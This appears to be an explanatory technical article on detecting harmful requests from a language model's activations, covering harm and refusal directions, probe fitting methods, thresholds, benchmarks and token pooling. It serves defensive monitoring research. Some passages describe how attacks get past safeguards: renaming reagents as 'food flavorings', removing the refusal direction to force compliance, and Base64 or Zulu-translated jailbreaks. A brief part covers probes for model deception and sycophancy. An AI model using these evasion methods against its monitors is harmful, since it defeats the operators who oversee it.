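# Detecting harmful content from a language model's activations: detection rates, false positives and performance on new attacks

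## How activations can reveal harmful content

Activation-based detection looks for signs of harmful content in a large language model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Companies that offer these models to the public train them to refuse certain requests, such as for help making weapons or writing malware. The training is imperfect, and users keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. Many developers therefore run a detector alongside the model. The detector can use the text alone, as an ordinary content filter does, or the model's activations, which differ on average between harmful and harmless text.

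### Activations, directions and projections

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers, several dozen in a large model. Each layer uses the list and those of earlier tokens to compute a result, which it adds to the list. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. An activation is the list for one token at one layer.

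If an activation had only three numbers, it would mark a point in a room. Suppose harmful prompts tended to produce points near the north wall and harmless prompts points near the south wall. The arrow from south to north would then be a harm direction, and a point's projection onto it would be how far north the point lies, regardless of its height or how far east it is. One arrow may not be enough. If hate speech pushed points north and questions about weapons pushed them east, the two arrows together would span the floor, which is a subspace. A point's projection onto the floor is the spot directly beneath it. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is no harder. To project an activation onto a direction of length one, you multiply each number in the activation by the matching number in the direction and add up the products.

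"Forbidden subspace" describes the span of one or more harm directions and isn't the name of a standard method. Papers more often call this a harmfulness, toxic or safety subspace. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025), for example, builds a harmfulness subspace from 55 directions, each for a different kind of harm. It finds that the subspace is low-rank, meaning that a small number of independent components account for most of the variation among the directions, which largely overlap. *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction* (2026) reports that one direction in one layer separates safe from unsafe concepts, in tests that covered fields from law to computer code and 16 languages besides English.

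Harmful and harmless prompts separate only after several layers. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) tracks the projection of a prompt's last token across layers, divided by the lengths of both vectors so that it falls between −1 and 1. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, harmful prompts stayed near zero for roughly the first eight layers, rose steadily through the middle ones and ended at about 0.4 or above. Harmless prompts stayed around zero throughout. The same pattern appeared in three other model families.

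One plausible reason is that early layers deal mainly with the surface of the text. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026), a study of a multilingual model, offers some support. It trained a classifier to guess a prompt's language from the activations. The classifier was right 99.6% of the time at layer 1, only 40% at layer 11, and 96% again by layer 18 (chance is 17%). The study located the detection of harm in those middle layers, where the prompt's language matters least. A detector's accuracy can therefore depend a good deal on which layer it uses.

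### From a score to an alarm

The usual detector is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on activations from examples labelled harmful or harmless. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) gives the simplest formula, *z* = *w* · *h* + *b*, where *h* is the activation, *w* is a list of weights of the same length, and *b* is a constant. The weights define a direction, and the score *z* is the projection of *h* onto that direction, multiplied by a fixed factor and shifted by *b*. A score above zero counts as harmful. The paper also tries curved boundaries and sets of 16 probes that flag an activation if any one probe does, which helps if harmful activations lie in several directions and no single flat boundary separates them all from the rest.

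A detector can use activations from the prompt, the reply, or both. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, used the prompt alone. That allows a decision before the model has written anything, and prompts make up the vast majority of the tokens a model processes. But an innocent-looking prompt can still lead to a harmful reply, and *Mitigating Toxicity from LLM Generations through Subspace Intervention* (2026) opens with an example. A detector that covers only the reply can miss harm that is clear only when the reply is read with the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who had a model refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings", so that the answer looked harmless to anyone who hadn't seen the question. Activations from the whole exchange cover both cases, and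 the detector can update its score with each new token of the reply.

The operator uses the score to decide how to handle an exchange. They can block it, log it for later review, or steer the model by changing its activations during generation, as the subspace intervention paper does to suppress toxic patterns. They can also escalate the exchange to a slower, more accurate classifier. Engineers call this arrangement a cascade, and Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ is one example. A false alarm that blocks an exchange denies the user an answer, whereas one that escalates it only uses some extra computing. The first stage of a cascade can therefore flag far more exchanges than a detector that blocks on its own.

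### Probes and text classifiers

The main alternative is a text classifier, which uses only the text. *Llama Guard* (2023), from Meta, is the standard example. It fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), to sort prompts and replies into categories of risk. The categories are part of the classifier's instructions, so an operator can adapt it to a different policy by rewriting the categories. Operators can also use a text classifier with any model, including one whose activations they can't access.

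Screening everything with a second language model is expensive. Using Claude 3.5 Haiku to screen for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet, according to Cunningham, Peng and colleagues. A probe instead reuses numbers that the guarded model has already computed. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compare the computation needed by an external classifier with that needed by a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters. They assume the model has 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation. With one multiplication and one addition for each number, the probe needs 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377 thousand, operations per token. An external classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about two operations per parameter, or 8 billion per token, about 21,000 times as many. Different assumptions about the model's size would change the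 ratio, but the probe would still need far less computation. This saving depends on the 27B model running anyway, because running it just to obtain its activations would take far more computation than running the small classifier.

The relatively large probes in *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) have 12.6 million parameters, still under 0.2% of the 8-billion-parameter model they monitor. The paper proposes them as a replacement for external guardrails. It tests only one model, uses only that model's final layer and leaves attacks on the probes to future work, so its results are better evidence that the probes need little compute than that they can replace guardrails.

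A probe is also specific to the model it was trained on, because other models arrange their activations differently. It can still work on closely related models, however. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested probes trained on base models from four families on the chat and reasoning models derived from them. The probes ranked harmful requests above harmless ones about as well as before, even though further training had rotated the relevant direction by up to 35 degrees.

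### Thresholds and error rates

To turn a probe's score into a decision, someone must set a threshold, the score above which the detector raises an alarm. The table shows an invented example in which a detector scores 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts between 0 and 1. The last two columns show the results of setting the threshold at the bottom of each score band.

| Score | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
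|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 to 1 | 60 | 1 | 60% | 1% |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 25 | 4 | 85% | 5% |
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 10 | 15 | 95% | 20% |
| 0 to 0.25 | 5 | 80 | 100% | 100% |

The detection rate, also called recall or the true-positive rate, is the share of harmful prompts that the detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that it flags. With the threshold at 0.50, the detector catches 60 + 25 = 85 harmful prompts and wrongly flags 1 + 4 = 5 harmless ones. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 catches ten more harmful prompts but wrongly flags fifteen more harmless ones. Only the threshold differs between the two rows, so a detection rate means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold.

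Comparing classifiers on false positives alone can favour the weaker one. *JailbreakBench* (2024), a benchmark for attacks and defences, compared six classifiers on 300 prompts and their replies, using human experts' labels as the standard. Llama Guard had the lowest false-positive rate, 9.0%, but missed 60.9% of the harmful cases. Its successor, Llama Guard 2, missed only 10.9%, with a false-positive rate of 13.2%.

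AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a random harmful item scores above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table's 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts form 10,000 pairs. The harmful prompt is in the higher band in 9,115 pairs, and the two prompts share a band in 710. Counting each tie as half gives 9,470, or an AUROC of about 0.95. Despite this respectable AUROC, the detector misses 40% of the harmful prompts at a false-positive rate of 1%, which shows that AUROC is an unreliable guide where false alarms must be very rare.

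Some papers instead report F1, which combines the detection rate with precision (the share of alarms that are correct). At a threshold of 0.50, the invented detector has a precision of 85 out of 90 and an F1 of about 0.89.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* warns that a threshold set on one dataset does not carry over to another, and advises operators to recalibrate on their own data. If all of a probe's scores rise on new data but it still ranks prompts correctly, its AUROC stays the same while its false positives increase. Such a difference between the data used to develop a detector and the data it later runs on is called a distribution shift.

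### The recurring benchmarks

Most of the prompts come from a handful of public datasets, four of which consist mainly of harmful requests. AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues published in 2023, is an early and widely used set. *HarmBench* (2024) has 510 harmful behaviours in seven categories, 400 of them text-only, and excludes requests that many people would make for good reasons. JailbreakBench pairs 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless ones that share their topic and form but ask for something different, such as a plan for a sham charity and a description of businesses that have misused donations. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) spreads 440 unsafe instructions evenly over 44 topics and rewords each in 20 ways, including slang, misspelling, translation and cipher.

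Researchers often take ordinary requests from the data behind *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023), which contains 52,000 everyday instructions and answers generated by an OpenAI model. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless requests written to sound harmful, such as how to kill a Python process (a running computer program), and 200 unsafe counterparts, such as how to kill a person. WildJailbreak, the dataset that accompanies *WildTeaming at Scale*, has 262,000 prompt-response pairs. It includes harmful requests, both plain and disguised as jailbreaks, and harmless requests that resemble them in form.

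The choice among these sets can matter as much as the choice of detector. The probes in *Safety Beyond the Interface* reached an F1 of 99% on WildJailbreak, but 83% and 84% on two other collections, BeaverTails and AEGIS 2.0. The sets also differ in ways unrelated to harm. Every AdvBench prompt is an order, as Xie and colleagues point out, whereas Röttger and colleagues wrote all of their prompts as questions. Some sets also overlap. In JailbreakBench, 18% of the harmful behaviours come from AdvBench and another 27% from HarmBench and a related competition, so a detector trained on one set may be tested on some of the same behaviours in another.

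### The refusal direction

Much of the current interest in directions goes back to *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), a study of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, Arditi and colleagues computed a direction by subtracting the average activations on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones. When they removed this direction from the activations at every layer and every token, models that had refused nearly all of JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests began to comply. When they added it, the models refused harmless requests. These results are stronger evidence that the models use the direction than a correlation between activations and labels would be.

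Later work found that more than one direction can control refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) finds cones of up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. Two of these directions typically have a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, or an angle of roughly 53 to 66 degrees. Steering along any of the 11 still produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

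A more important complication for detection is that refusing a request is different from representing it as harmful. Zhao and colleagues (2025), whose work *Minionese* (2026) summarises, found a harmfulness direction at the tokens of the instruction and a separate refusal direction at the tokens just after it. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* likewise finds that the change in activations that accompanies a refusal is nearly at right angles to the harm direction at every layer, and is largest in the late layers. According to Zhao and colleagues, a jailbreak can suppress the refusal without removing the representation of harm. A probe that tracks refusal would then miss a successful jailbreak that a probe aligned with harm could still detect.

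## Finding the directions that mark harm

A probe's training examples and the method that turns them into a direction determine whether the probe tracks harm, refusal or something else. Most methods compare the activations of harmful and harmless prompts at one layer and one token position. Two methods can produce quite different directions from the same data, mainly because they treat the variation within each group of prompts differently.

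### The difference of means

The simplest method subtracts the average harmless activation from the average harmful one, as Arditi and colleagues did to find the refusal direction. If *H* and *N* are the harmful and harmless averages, the direction is *w* = (*H* − *N*) / |*H* − *N*|, where dividing by the length |*H* − *N*| gives *w* a length of one. The score of a new activation *h* is the dot product *w* · *h*, its projection onto *w*.

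Suppose an activation has only two numbers, the harmless average is (1, 1) and the harmful average is (4, 5). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so *w* is (0.6, 0.8). The two averages score 1.4 and 6.4, and a threshold halfway between them is 3.9. A new prompt at (3, 3) scores 1.8 + 2.4 = 4.2, which is above the threshold, so the detector flags it.

The method picks up every consistent difference between the two sets, including those unrelated to harm. Matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts limit this problem. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026), which uses such directions to check whether someone has altered a model's safety training, pairs a question about building an explosive device at home with the same question about a birdhouse. Public datasets rarely match so well. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable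 Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) drew harmful prompts from AdvBench and harmless ones from Alpaca. Every AdvBench prompt in the sample ended in a punctuation mark and almost no Alpaca prompt did, so checking only the last character would have given an AUROC above 0.99. Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation before fitting anything, but other differences in style between the two datasets are harder to remove.

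The difference of means also ignores how widely the activations spread around their averages. Suppose that in the example above, the activations within each class vary little in their first number (a variance of 1) and a lot in their second (a variance of 16). The first number then separates the classes much better, even though the averages differ more in the second. Fisher's linear discriminant, which dates from 1936, accounts for this spread. Its direction is proportional to *Σ*⁻¹(*H* − *N*), where *Σ* is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each number varies within a class and how the numbers vary together. If the two numbers vary independently, the formula divides each difference by that number's variance. This gives 3/1 and 4/16, or (3, 0.25), which depends almost entirely on the first number. When the spread is the same in every direction, Fisher's formula and the difference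 of means give the same direction.

*Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction* uses Fisher's formula to compute a direction at every layer from 500 prompts, then keeps the layer whose direction best ranks another 100 prompts. But *Σ* is hard to estimate. For activations of 2,000 numbers, it has about two million distinct entries, far more than a few hundred prompts can determine. The difference of means needs much less data, and in Llorente-Saguer's tests it stopped improving at about 50 examples per class.

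### Logistic regression and related probes

Logistic regression converts the probe's score *z* = *w* · *h* + *b* into a probability of harm, 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)), and repeatedly adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *b* to bring that probability closer to 1 for the harmful examples and 0 for the harmless ones. Examples near the boundary or on the wrong side of it have a large effect on the adjustments, while those far on the correct side have almost none. The difference of means counts every example in a class equally.

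A support vector machine goes further and ignores examples that are on the correct side by a wide enough margin. The difference may not matter much in practice. *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation* trained both kinds of probe on its chosen layer, and their F1 scores on the English tests never differed by more than 0.012 for Llama-3.2-3B, the largest Llama model it tested.

Llorente-Saguer tried to optimize AUROC directly. Because AUROC only counts correctly ranked pairs, it changes in jumps as the direction turns, which leaves an optimizer no slope to follow. Llorente-Saguer therefore replaced each pair's score of 0 or 1 with a smooth curve between the two, then turned the direction step by step, starting from the difference of means. The final direction was on average only 9 degrees from the starting one. Mean AUROC rose from 0.975 to 0.982, but the detection rate at 1% false positives rose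 from 71% to 80%.

### Paired differences and JBShield

Singular value decomposition (SVD) is a standard way to find the main directions in a table of numbers. To apply it here, you pair each harmful prompt with a harmless one, subtract the harmless prompt's activation from the harmful prompt's, and make each difference a row of the table. SVD first finds the direction along which the rows have the largest total squared projection. Each later direction is the best one at right angles to all the earlier ones, so SVD can supply a subspace as well as a single direction.

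*JBShield* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) keeps only the leading direction from each of two contrasts. The first, harmful prompts minus harmless ones, gives a "toxic concept", and the second, jailbreak prompts minus plain harmful ones, gives a "jailbreak concept" meant to capture whatever makes the model comply.

To test a new prompt, JBShield subtracts the average harmless activation from the activation of the prompt's last token, then computes the cosine similarity between the result and the toxic direction. At another layer, it subtracts the average harmful activation and compares the result with the jailbreak direction. For each concept, it uses the layer where the two kinds of prompt have the least similar activations. It flags the prompt only if both similarities exceed their thresholds. It should therefore not flag a harmless request in jailbreak wording or a plain harmful request,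 which the model will probably refuse anyway.

Each threshold maximizes the detection rate minus the false-positive rate on the calibration prompts. This rule gives equal weight to a one-point rise in false positives and a one-point drop in detection, which is a poor choice for an operator whose traffic is almost all harmless.

Zhang and colleagues calibrated JBShield separately for each attack, using 30 harmless, 30 harmful and 30 jailbreak prompts. Its accuracy averaged 0.95 and its F1 score 0.94 across nine attacks and five models. The two-concept rule was less reliable on some models when the researchers replaced the harmful request in each of 850 jailbreak prompts with a harmless one. JBShield correctly passed 91% to 97% of these prompts on three of the models, but wrongly flagged about 81% on Mistral-7B and Vicuna-13B. On those two models, the jailbreak wording alone usually triggered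 both halves of the test.

The method of pairing may be part of the reason. Ideally the two prompts in a pair would differ only in harmfulness, but such pairs are hard to find in real datasets, so Zhang and colleagues paired prompts at random. They argue from their detection results that random pairs are good enough. But the difference between two random prompts also reflects things such as topic, length and style. SVD picks out large differences whether or not they are consistent across pairs, so the direction it finds can tilt towards whatever varies most. The table shows the results of three methods on the two-number example above, which has variances of 1 and 16.

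| Method | Direction | Gap between the class averages, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | (0.60, 0.80) | 1.5 |
| Fisher's discriminant | (1.00, 0.08) | 3.2 |
| SVD of randomly paired differences | (0.28, 0.96) | 1.2 |

Fisher's formula gives less weight to the noisy second number, while SVD gives it more. If the pairs were well matched, subtraction would cancel most of the noise, and SVD would return nearly the same direction as the difference of means.

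Zhang and colleagues also checked what their directions represent by finding the highest-scoring tokens for each one. They used the matrix at the end of the language model, which converts an activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. In Mistral-7B, the top tokens for the toxic direction computed from plain harmful prompts included "caution" and "warning", and those for the jailbreak directions of several attacks included "sure" and "yes", which fit the labels well. The researchers also computed toxic directions from the jailbreak prompts of each attack. The top tokens for these included "decode" and "base" for attacks written in Base64, which encodes text as strings of letters and digits, and "translate" for attacks translated into Zulu. These directions evidently captured the format of the attack along with any harm in it.

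### One probe for each kind of harm

Another way to build a subspace is to train a separate probe for each kind of harm and combine their directions. Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) did this for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, the study of 55 harm directions introduced earlier. For each kind of harm, such as employment scams or weapons, they trained a logistic regression probe on 10 harmful prompts and 10 harmless ones from Alpaca. They used the output of each layer's attention step, before the layer adds it to the residual stream, because probes did slightly better there. The probes averaged about 90% accuracy on held-out prompts from the same data.

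They then stacked the 55 weight vectors into a table and applied SVD. Each direction SVD returns has a singular value, *σ*, and *σ*² is the total squared length of the rows along that direction. The effective rank is the smallest number of directions whose *σ*² values add up to a chosen share of the total. With the share set at 95%, the effective rank was 1 at every layer except the second-to-last. If the weight vectors have similar lengths, a rank of 1 means they typically lie within about 13 degrees of one common direction. Qwen2-7B-Instruct showed a similar pattern, but only at a lower share.

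Every probe contrasted its kind of harm with prompts from Alpaca, so any feature that distinguishes Alpaca from the harmful dataset, including its style, would make all 55 directions more alike. Their similarity therefore doesn't show that the model represents all harm along a single line. Some of the study's other results suggest that the probes had learned little about particular harms. The remaining differences among the weight vectors were unrelated to the dataset's broader categories of harm. Shah and colleagues also listed the ten highest-scoring words for several of the probes, and the lists for weapons (at layer 16) and data theft (at layer 19) shared nine words, including "Halifax", "spokesman" and "the".

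Shah and colleagues also removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left. Average accuracy fell only from about 90% to 87%. The original probes' directions may nearly coincide, but the activations also contain information about harm outside those directions.

Llorente-Saguer ran a similar test and found a much larger drop. Removing the difference-of-means direction left refitted detectors with an average AUROC of only 0.60 or 0.78, depending on how the study combined the tokens. The results may differ partly because the studies removed different directions. Removing the difference of means makes the two class averages coincide on the fitting data, which leaves little signal for a linear detector. The averages generally stay some distance apart when the weights of a logistic regression probe are removed instead, and a new probe can use that gap.

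### Scoring an activation against a subspace

Once the directions are at right angles to one another and have length one, as those from SVD do, a detector can measure how much of an activation lies in their span. One natural score is the share of the activation's squared length that lies inside the subspace:

share = (sum of the squared projections onto the directions) / (squared length of the activation)

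Suppose each activation has three numbers and the forbidden subspace is the span of the first two axes. A harmful request with activation (3, 4, 12) has a squared length of 9 + 16 + 144 = 169, of which 25 lies inside the subspace, so it scores 25/169, or about 0.15. A harmless request with activation (1, 0, 12) scores 1/145, or about 0.007. Any threshold between those scores separates the two requests.

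Suppose a harmful request of a kind missing from the training data has an activation of (0, 1, 12). It also scores 1/145, so any threshold that flags it will flag the harmless request too. The subspace contains only the directions found from the training examples. A new kind of harm may still project onto those directions, but the method does not guarantee that it will.

The score has two other weaknesses. Squaring discards the sign, so an activation at (−3, −4, 12) also scores 0.15, even though it is on the opposite side of both axes, where the most clearly harmless prompts might be. A large component outside the subspace also lowers the score, so the harmful request would score only 0.015 at (3, 4, 40), even though its projection is the same as before. Shah and colleagues avoid the first problem by running all 55 probes separately and using the highest score. This keeps the sign of each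 probe, but any of the 55 can raise a false alarm. Accuracy on harmful and harmless prompts from other datasets averaged only 65%.

### Learning from harmless text alone

A detector could learn what harmless activations look like and flag anything that deviates from them. It would not need examples of every harm, and in principle it could also detect new kinds. Llorente-Saguer tested two versions. One measures the angle between an activation and the average harmless activation. The other uses the first principal component of the harmless activations, which is the direction along which they vary most.

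Neither worked well. On all 12 models, their AUROC stayed below 0.78, and they caught fewer than 5% of harmful prompts at a false-positive rate of 1%. Even those AUROC figures overstate performance, because the study reversed the scores of any of these detectors that ranked harmless prompts above harmful ones, which requires labelled harmful examples. Prompts can be unusual in many ways, most of them unrelated to harm, so a detector trained on everyday instructions may score a question about medieval tax law as more unusual than a plainly worded request for malware.

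### Is there a single harm direction?

Llorente-Saguer's main experiments tested how much the harm direction depends on the model and on how activations are extracted. The 12 models have 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters and come from four families, each in three versions: the base model, one trained to follow instructions, and an "abliterated" one with the refusal direction removed from its weights. Llorente-Saguer computed each direction from 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts, chose the layer using another 50 of each, and used HarmBench, JailbreakBench and XSTest only for the final evaluation. All the prompts are single messages in English, so the results do not cover longer conversations or other languages.

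The study compared two of the several ways to combine the activations of a prompt's tokens into one, using the four instruction-following models. One uses only the last token's activation. The other, max-pooling, takes the highest value in each dimension across all the tokens. If a prompt's two tokens had activations (1, 5) and (4, 2), the first method would give (4, 2) and max-pooling would give (4, 5), which is not the activation of either token.

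At the same layer of the same model, the harm directions from these two procedures lay about 73 degrees apart on average, so only about 9% of each one's squared length lay along the other. They were still closer than chance, since a random direction lay about 88 degrees from the harm direction in these models. Both directions detected harm almost perfectly. Each also worked on activations from the other procedure, with an average AUROC of 0.98 for the max-pooled direction and 0.94 for the last-token one.

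Llorente-Saguer then removed the last-token direction from the activations and refitted the detectors. The AUROC of last-token detection fell by 0.19 to 0.40, while that of max-pooled detection changed by at most 0.02. Removing a "harm direction" identified from last-token results would therefore leave an equally good max-pooled detector almost unaffected.

Llorente-Saguer concludes that a probe finds a direction that suits one way of extracting activations, which may not be the feature the model uses. The measurements don't show whether the two directions reflect one underlying feature or separate ones. Separate features are a real possibility, because Arditi and colleagues also used last-token activations to find the refusal direction.

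Training can also change the direction. In three of the four families, instruction training rotated the max-pooled direction by 17 to 39 degrees, and the base model's direction still worked almost as well on the trained model. In Gemma-3, the direction rotated by 73 degrees. The base model's direction still had an AUROC of 0.92, but its detection rate at 1% false positives was 58 percentage points lower than that of a newly fitted direction. An operator who updates a model therefore can't assume that the old probe still works, even if the new model belongs to the same family.

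The separation between harmful and harmless prompts was more stable than the direction. Removing refusal from the weights changed AUROC by no more than 0.003. Base models, which have had no safety training, reached 0.97 or more with their own directions. These results are hard to reconcile with the premise of *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* that safety training creates the separation and that removing the training collapses it. In these small models, the separation existed without safety training, although safety training may well widen it.

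### The dispute over a distinct safety subspace

Two recent papers appear to disagree about whether activations represent harmful content separately from other content, largely because they measured different things. *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation* reports a single direction that separates safe from unsafe content. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah et al., 2025) finds no subspace specific to safety in either the activations or the weights.

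*Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation* fits a new "single direction" for each field and each language, on the grounds that what counts as unsafe varies between them. With Llama-3.2-3B, F1 was 0.99 for finance, about 0.8 for social media, and about 0.75 for ToxiGen, a dataset of subtle and implicit hate speech. The paper acknowledges that a single direction doesn't fully capture subtle harm.

It also claims causal evidence that its directions control how the model represents safety, but the test is circular. The test subtracts a multiple of the probe's direction from an unsafe activation, passes the result back to the same probe, and counts how often the verdict changes to safe. Subtracting enough of *w* from *h* must lower *w* · *h*, whatever the model does with that direction. Arditi and colleagues' refusal experiments were more informative because they measured changes in what the model wrote.

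Ponkshe and colleagues measured how far the activations from useful and harmful prompts occupy the same subspace. They ran 5,000 prompts from each of three datasets through several Llama and Qwen models. Mathematics problems from MATH stood for useful requests, and the harmful prompts came from BeaverTails and ToxiGen. For each prompt, they recorded the activation of the last token the model generated. They then used SVD to find each dataset's main subspace, which is spanned by the fewest leading directions that together hold a chosen share of the activations' total squared length. To calculate the overlap between two main subspaces, they took the directions of the smaller one and averaged the share of each direction's squared length that lies inside the larger one. The overlap is 0 if the subspaces are at right angles and 1 if the larger contains the smaller.

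The useful and harmful subspaces overlapped more than random ones would, and in some cases more than the two harmful subspaces did with each other. Ponkshe and colleagues take this as evidence that models process harmful and useful prompts through shared representations, and that safety is not linearly separable.

The evidence supports the claim about shared representations, but the overlap measure can't show whether the two classes are separable. Suppose each activation consists of three numbers. The first two vary with topic and style, anywhere from −10 to 10, in harmful and harmless prompts alike. The third is always 1 for harmful prompts and −1 for harmless ones. The first two axes hold more than 98% of the squared length in both classes, so both have the same main subspace and the overlap is 1, its maximum. A probe that uses only the third number still makes no errors. SVD of all the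 activations finds the directions in which they are large, whereas a probe needs a direction in which the gap between the classes is large compared with the spread, even if that gap is tiny compared with the variation in topic.

Llorente-Saguer's measurements fit this picture. The harm direction lay about 82 degrees from the first principal component of the harmless activations, so the direction in which harmless prompts vary most contributes very little to the harm direction. This is weak evidence, because almost any two directions in a space of a thousand dimensions are close to perpendicular, and the comparison covers only one component. The frequent success of linear probes on standard benchmarks is stronger evidence that both findings can hold.

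The results of Ponkshe and colleagues count against building a forbidden subspace by collecting harmful prompts, taking the main directions of their activations, and flagging whatever projects strongly onto them. Much of that subspace would represent general features of text, so harmless prompts would project onto it too. Contrasting harmful prompts with harmless ones removes the features that both sets share, and it removes more of them when the sets are more closely matched.

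The results also suggest caution about removing harmful behaviour from a model instead of detecting it. Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned models on a mixture of mathematics and harmful examples, then removed the part of the weight changes that lay along the main directions of earlier safety or alignment training. The models became less harmful, but they also lost much of what they had learned about mathematics. Removing a direction can damage any useful ability that depends on it. A detector avoids this problem because it leaves the model unchanged and only needs harmful and harmless examples to differ along that direction.

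## Turning token scores into one alarm

A harm direction gives a score for every activation, and a 1,000-token prompt produces 32,000 activations in a model with 32 layers. The detector has to reduce these scores to a single decision. Most detectors use one layer and combine the scores of its tokens, a step called pooling.

### Choosing a layer

Researchers usually pick a layer by cross-validation. They split the training examples into, say, five parts, fit a probe to four and test it on the fifth, repeating until each part has been the test set. They do this at every layer and keep the layer with the best average score. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) did this for three behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Of the model's 32 layers, layer 12 was best for deception, 19 for sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief)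 and 20 for recognising high-stakes situations. These behaviours are not the same as harmful content, but the results suggest that the best layer may also differ between types of harm.

The best layer also depends on the model. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, used the same high-stakes training data with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and chose layer 31 of 80, which is 39% of the way through the model, compared with 63% in the smaller one.

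Cross-validation is little help in choosing a layer when many layers do almost equally well on the training data. For deception, every layer from 11 to 20 had an AUROC of at least 0.996. Yet the best probe at the chosen layer reached only 0.71 on a test in which the model played characters with a reason to lie. The tiny differences between the layers' training scores could not show which layer would do best on that test.

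A detector can avoid relying on a single layer by joining the activations from several layers into one long list and fitting a single direction to it. Cunningham and colleagues got their best results using every layer, and performance fell as they used fewer.

Besides the residual stream, a probe can read either of the two outputs that each layer adds to it. One comes from an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the other from an MLP step, a small network that processes each token separately. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) compared all three sources in three models. On questions about chemical weapons, probes on the MLP output scored 7 to 12 percentage points higher than probes on the residual stream, on a version of AUROC that gives more weight to low false-positive rates. The gains on biological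 questions were smaller, and the best source varied by model.

### Six ways to pool the tokens

Suppose the tokens of a six-token prompt score −3, −2, 4, −1, −3 and −3, and the detector raises an alarm when the combined score is above 0. In the table, *z*ₜ is the score of token *t*, and *n* is the number of tokens.

| Rule | Formula | Result | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | *z*ₙ | −3 | No |
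| Mean | (*z*₁ + … + *z*ₙ) / *n* | −1.33 | No |
| Maximum | highest *z*ₜ | 4 | Yes |
| Three-token rolling mean | highest (*z*ₜ₋₂ + *z*ₜ₋₁ + *z*ₜ) / 3 | 0.33 | Yes |
| Recurrence, with *α* = 0.5 | highest *s*ₜ, where *s*ₜ = *αz*ₜ + (1 − *α*)*s*ₜ₋₁ and *s*₀ = 0 | 1.13 | Yes |
| Attention | *a*₁*z*₁ + … + *a*ₙ*z*ₙ | Depends on the weights *a*ₜ | Depends |

Whether an alarm is right depends on what produced the score of 4. It could be a harmful request surrounded by innocent text, which the last token and the mean miss, or the name of a toxin in a question about laboratory safety, for which the maximum and the rolling mean raise a false alarm. The six scores are the same in both cases, so no pooling rule can get both right.

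The **last-token** rule uses only the final token's score. Each token's activation draws on all the tokens before it, so the last one could in principle summarise the whole prompt. The rule fails when later text pushes the activation away from the harm direction. McKenzie and colleagues found it consistently poor at spotting high-stakes conversations, where the evidence is spread over the whole text. Bajwa and Poesio got a similar result, with an AUROC of 0.69 for the last token and up to 0.77 for the mean over tokens. For sycophancy, however, the last token did best, at 0.88. The replies in that test followed a template and usually differed only in the final word, so averaging diluted that difference.

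Taking the **mean** of the token scores dilutes a high score, and the effect grows with the length of the text. If 999 tokens score −2 and one scores 4, the mean is −1.994, compared with −2 without the high score. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested a mean probe on requests for help with cyberattacks placed inside very long prompts made up mostly of code. The probe missed 99% of them.

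**Attention** averages the token scores using weights that depend on the activations. The weight of token *t* is *a*ₜ = exp(*q* · *h*ₜ) / Σ exp(*q* · *h*ⱼ), where *h*ₜ is the token's activation, the sum runs over all the tokens, and *q* is a list of numbers called the query. Training sets the query along with the probe's other parameters, and the same query is used for every prompt. If the other five tokens in the example have equal weights, the detector raises an alarm when the third token has more than 37.5% of the total weight.

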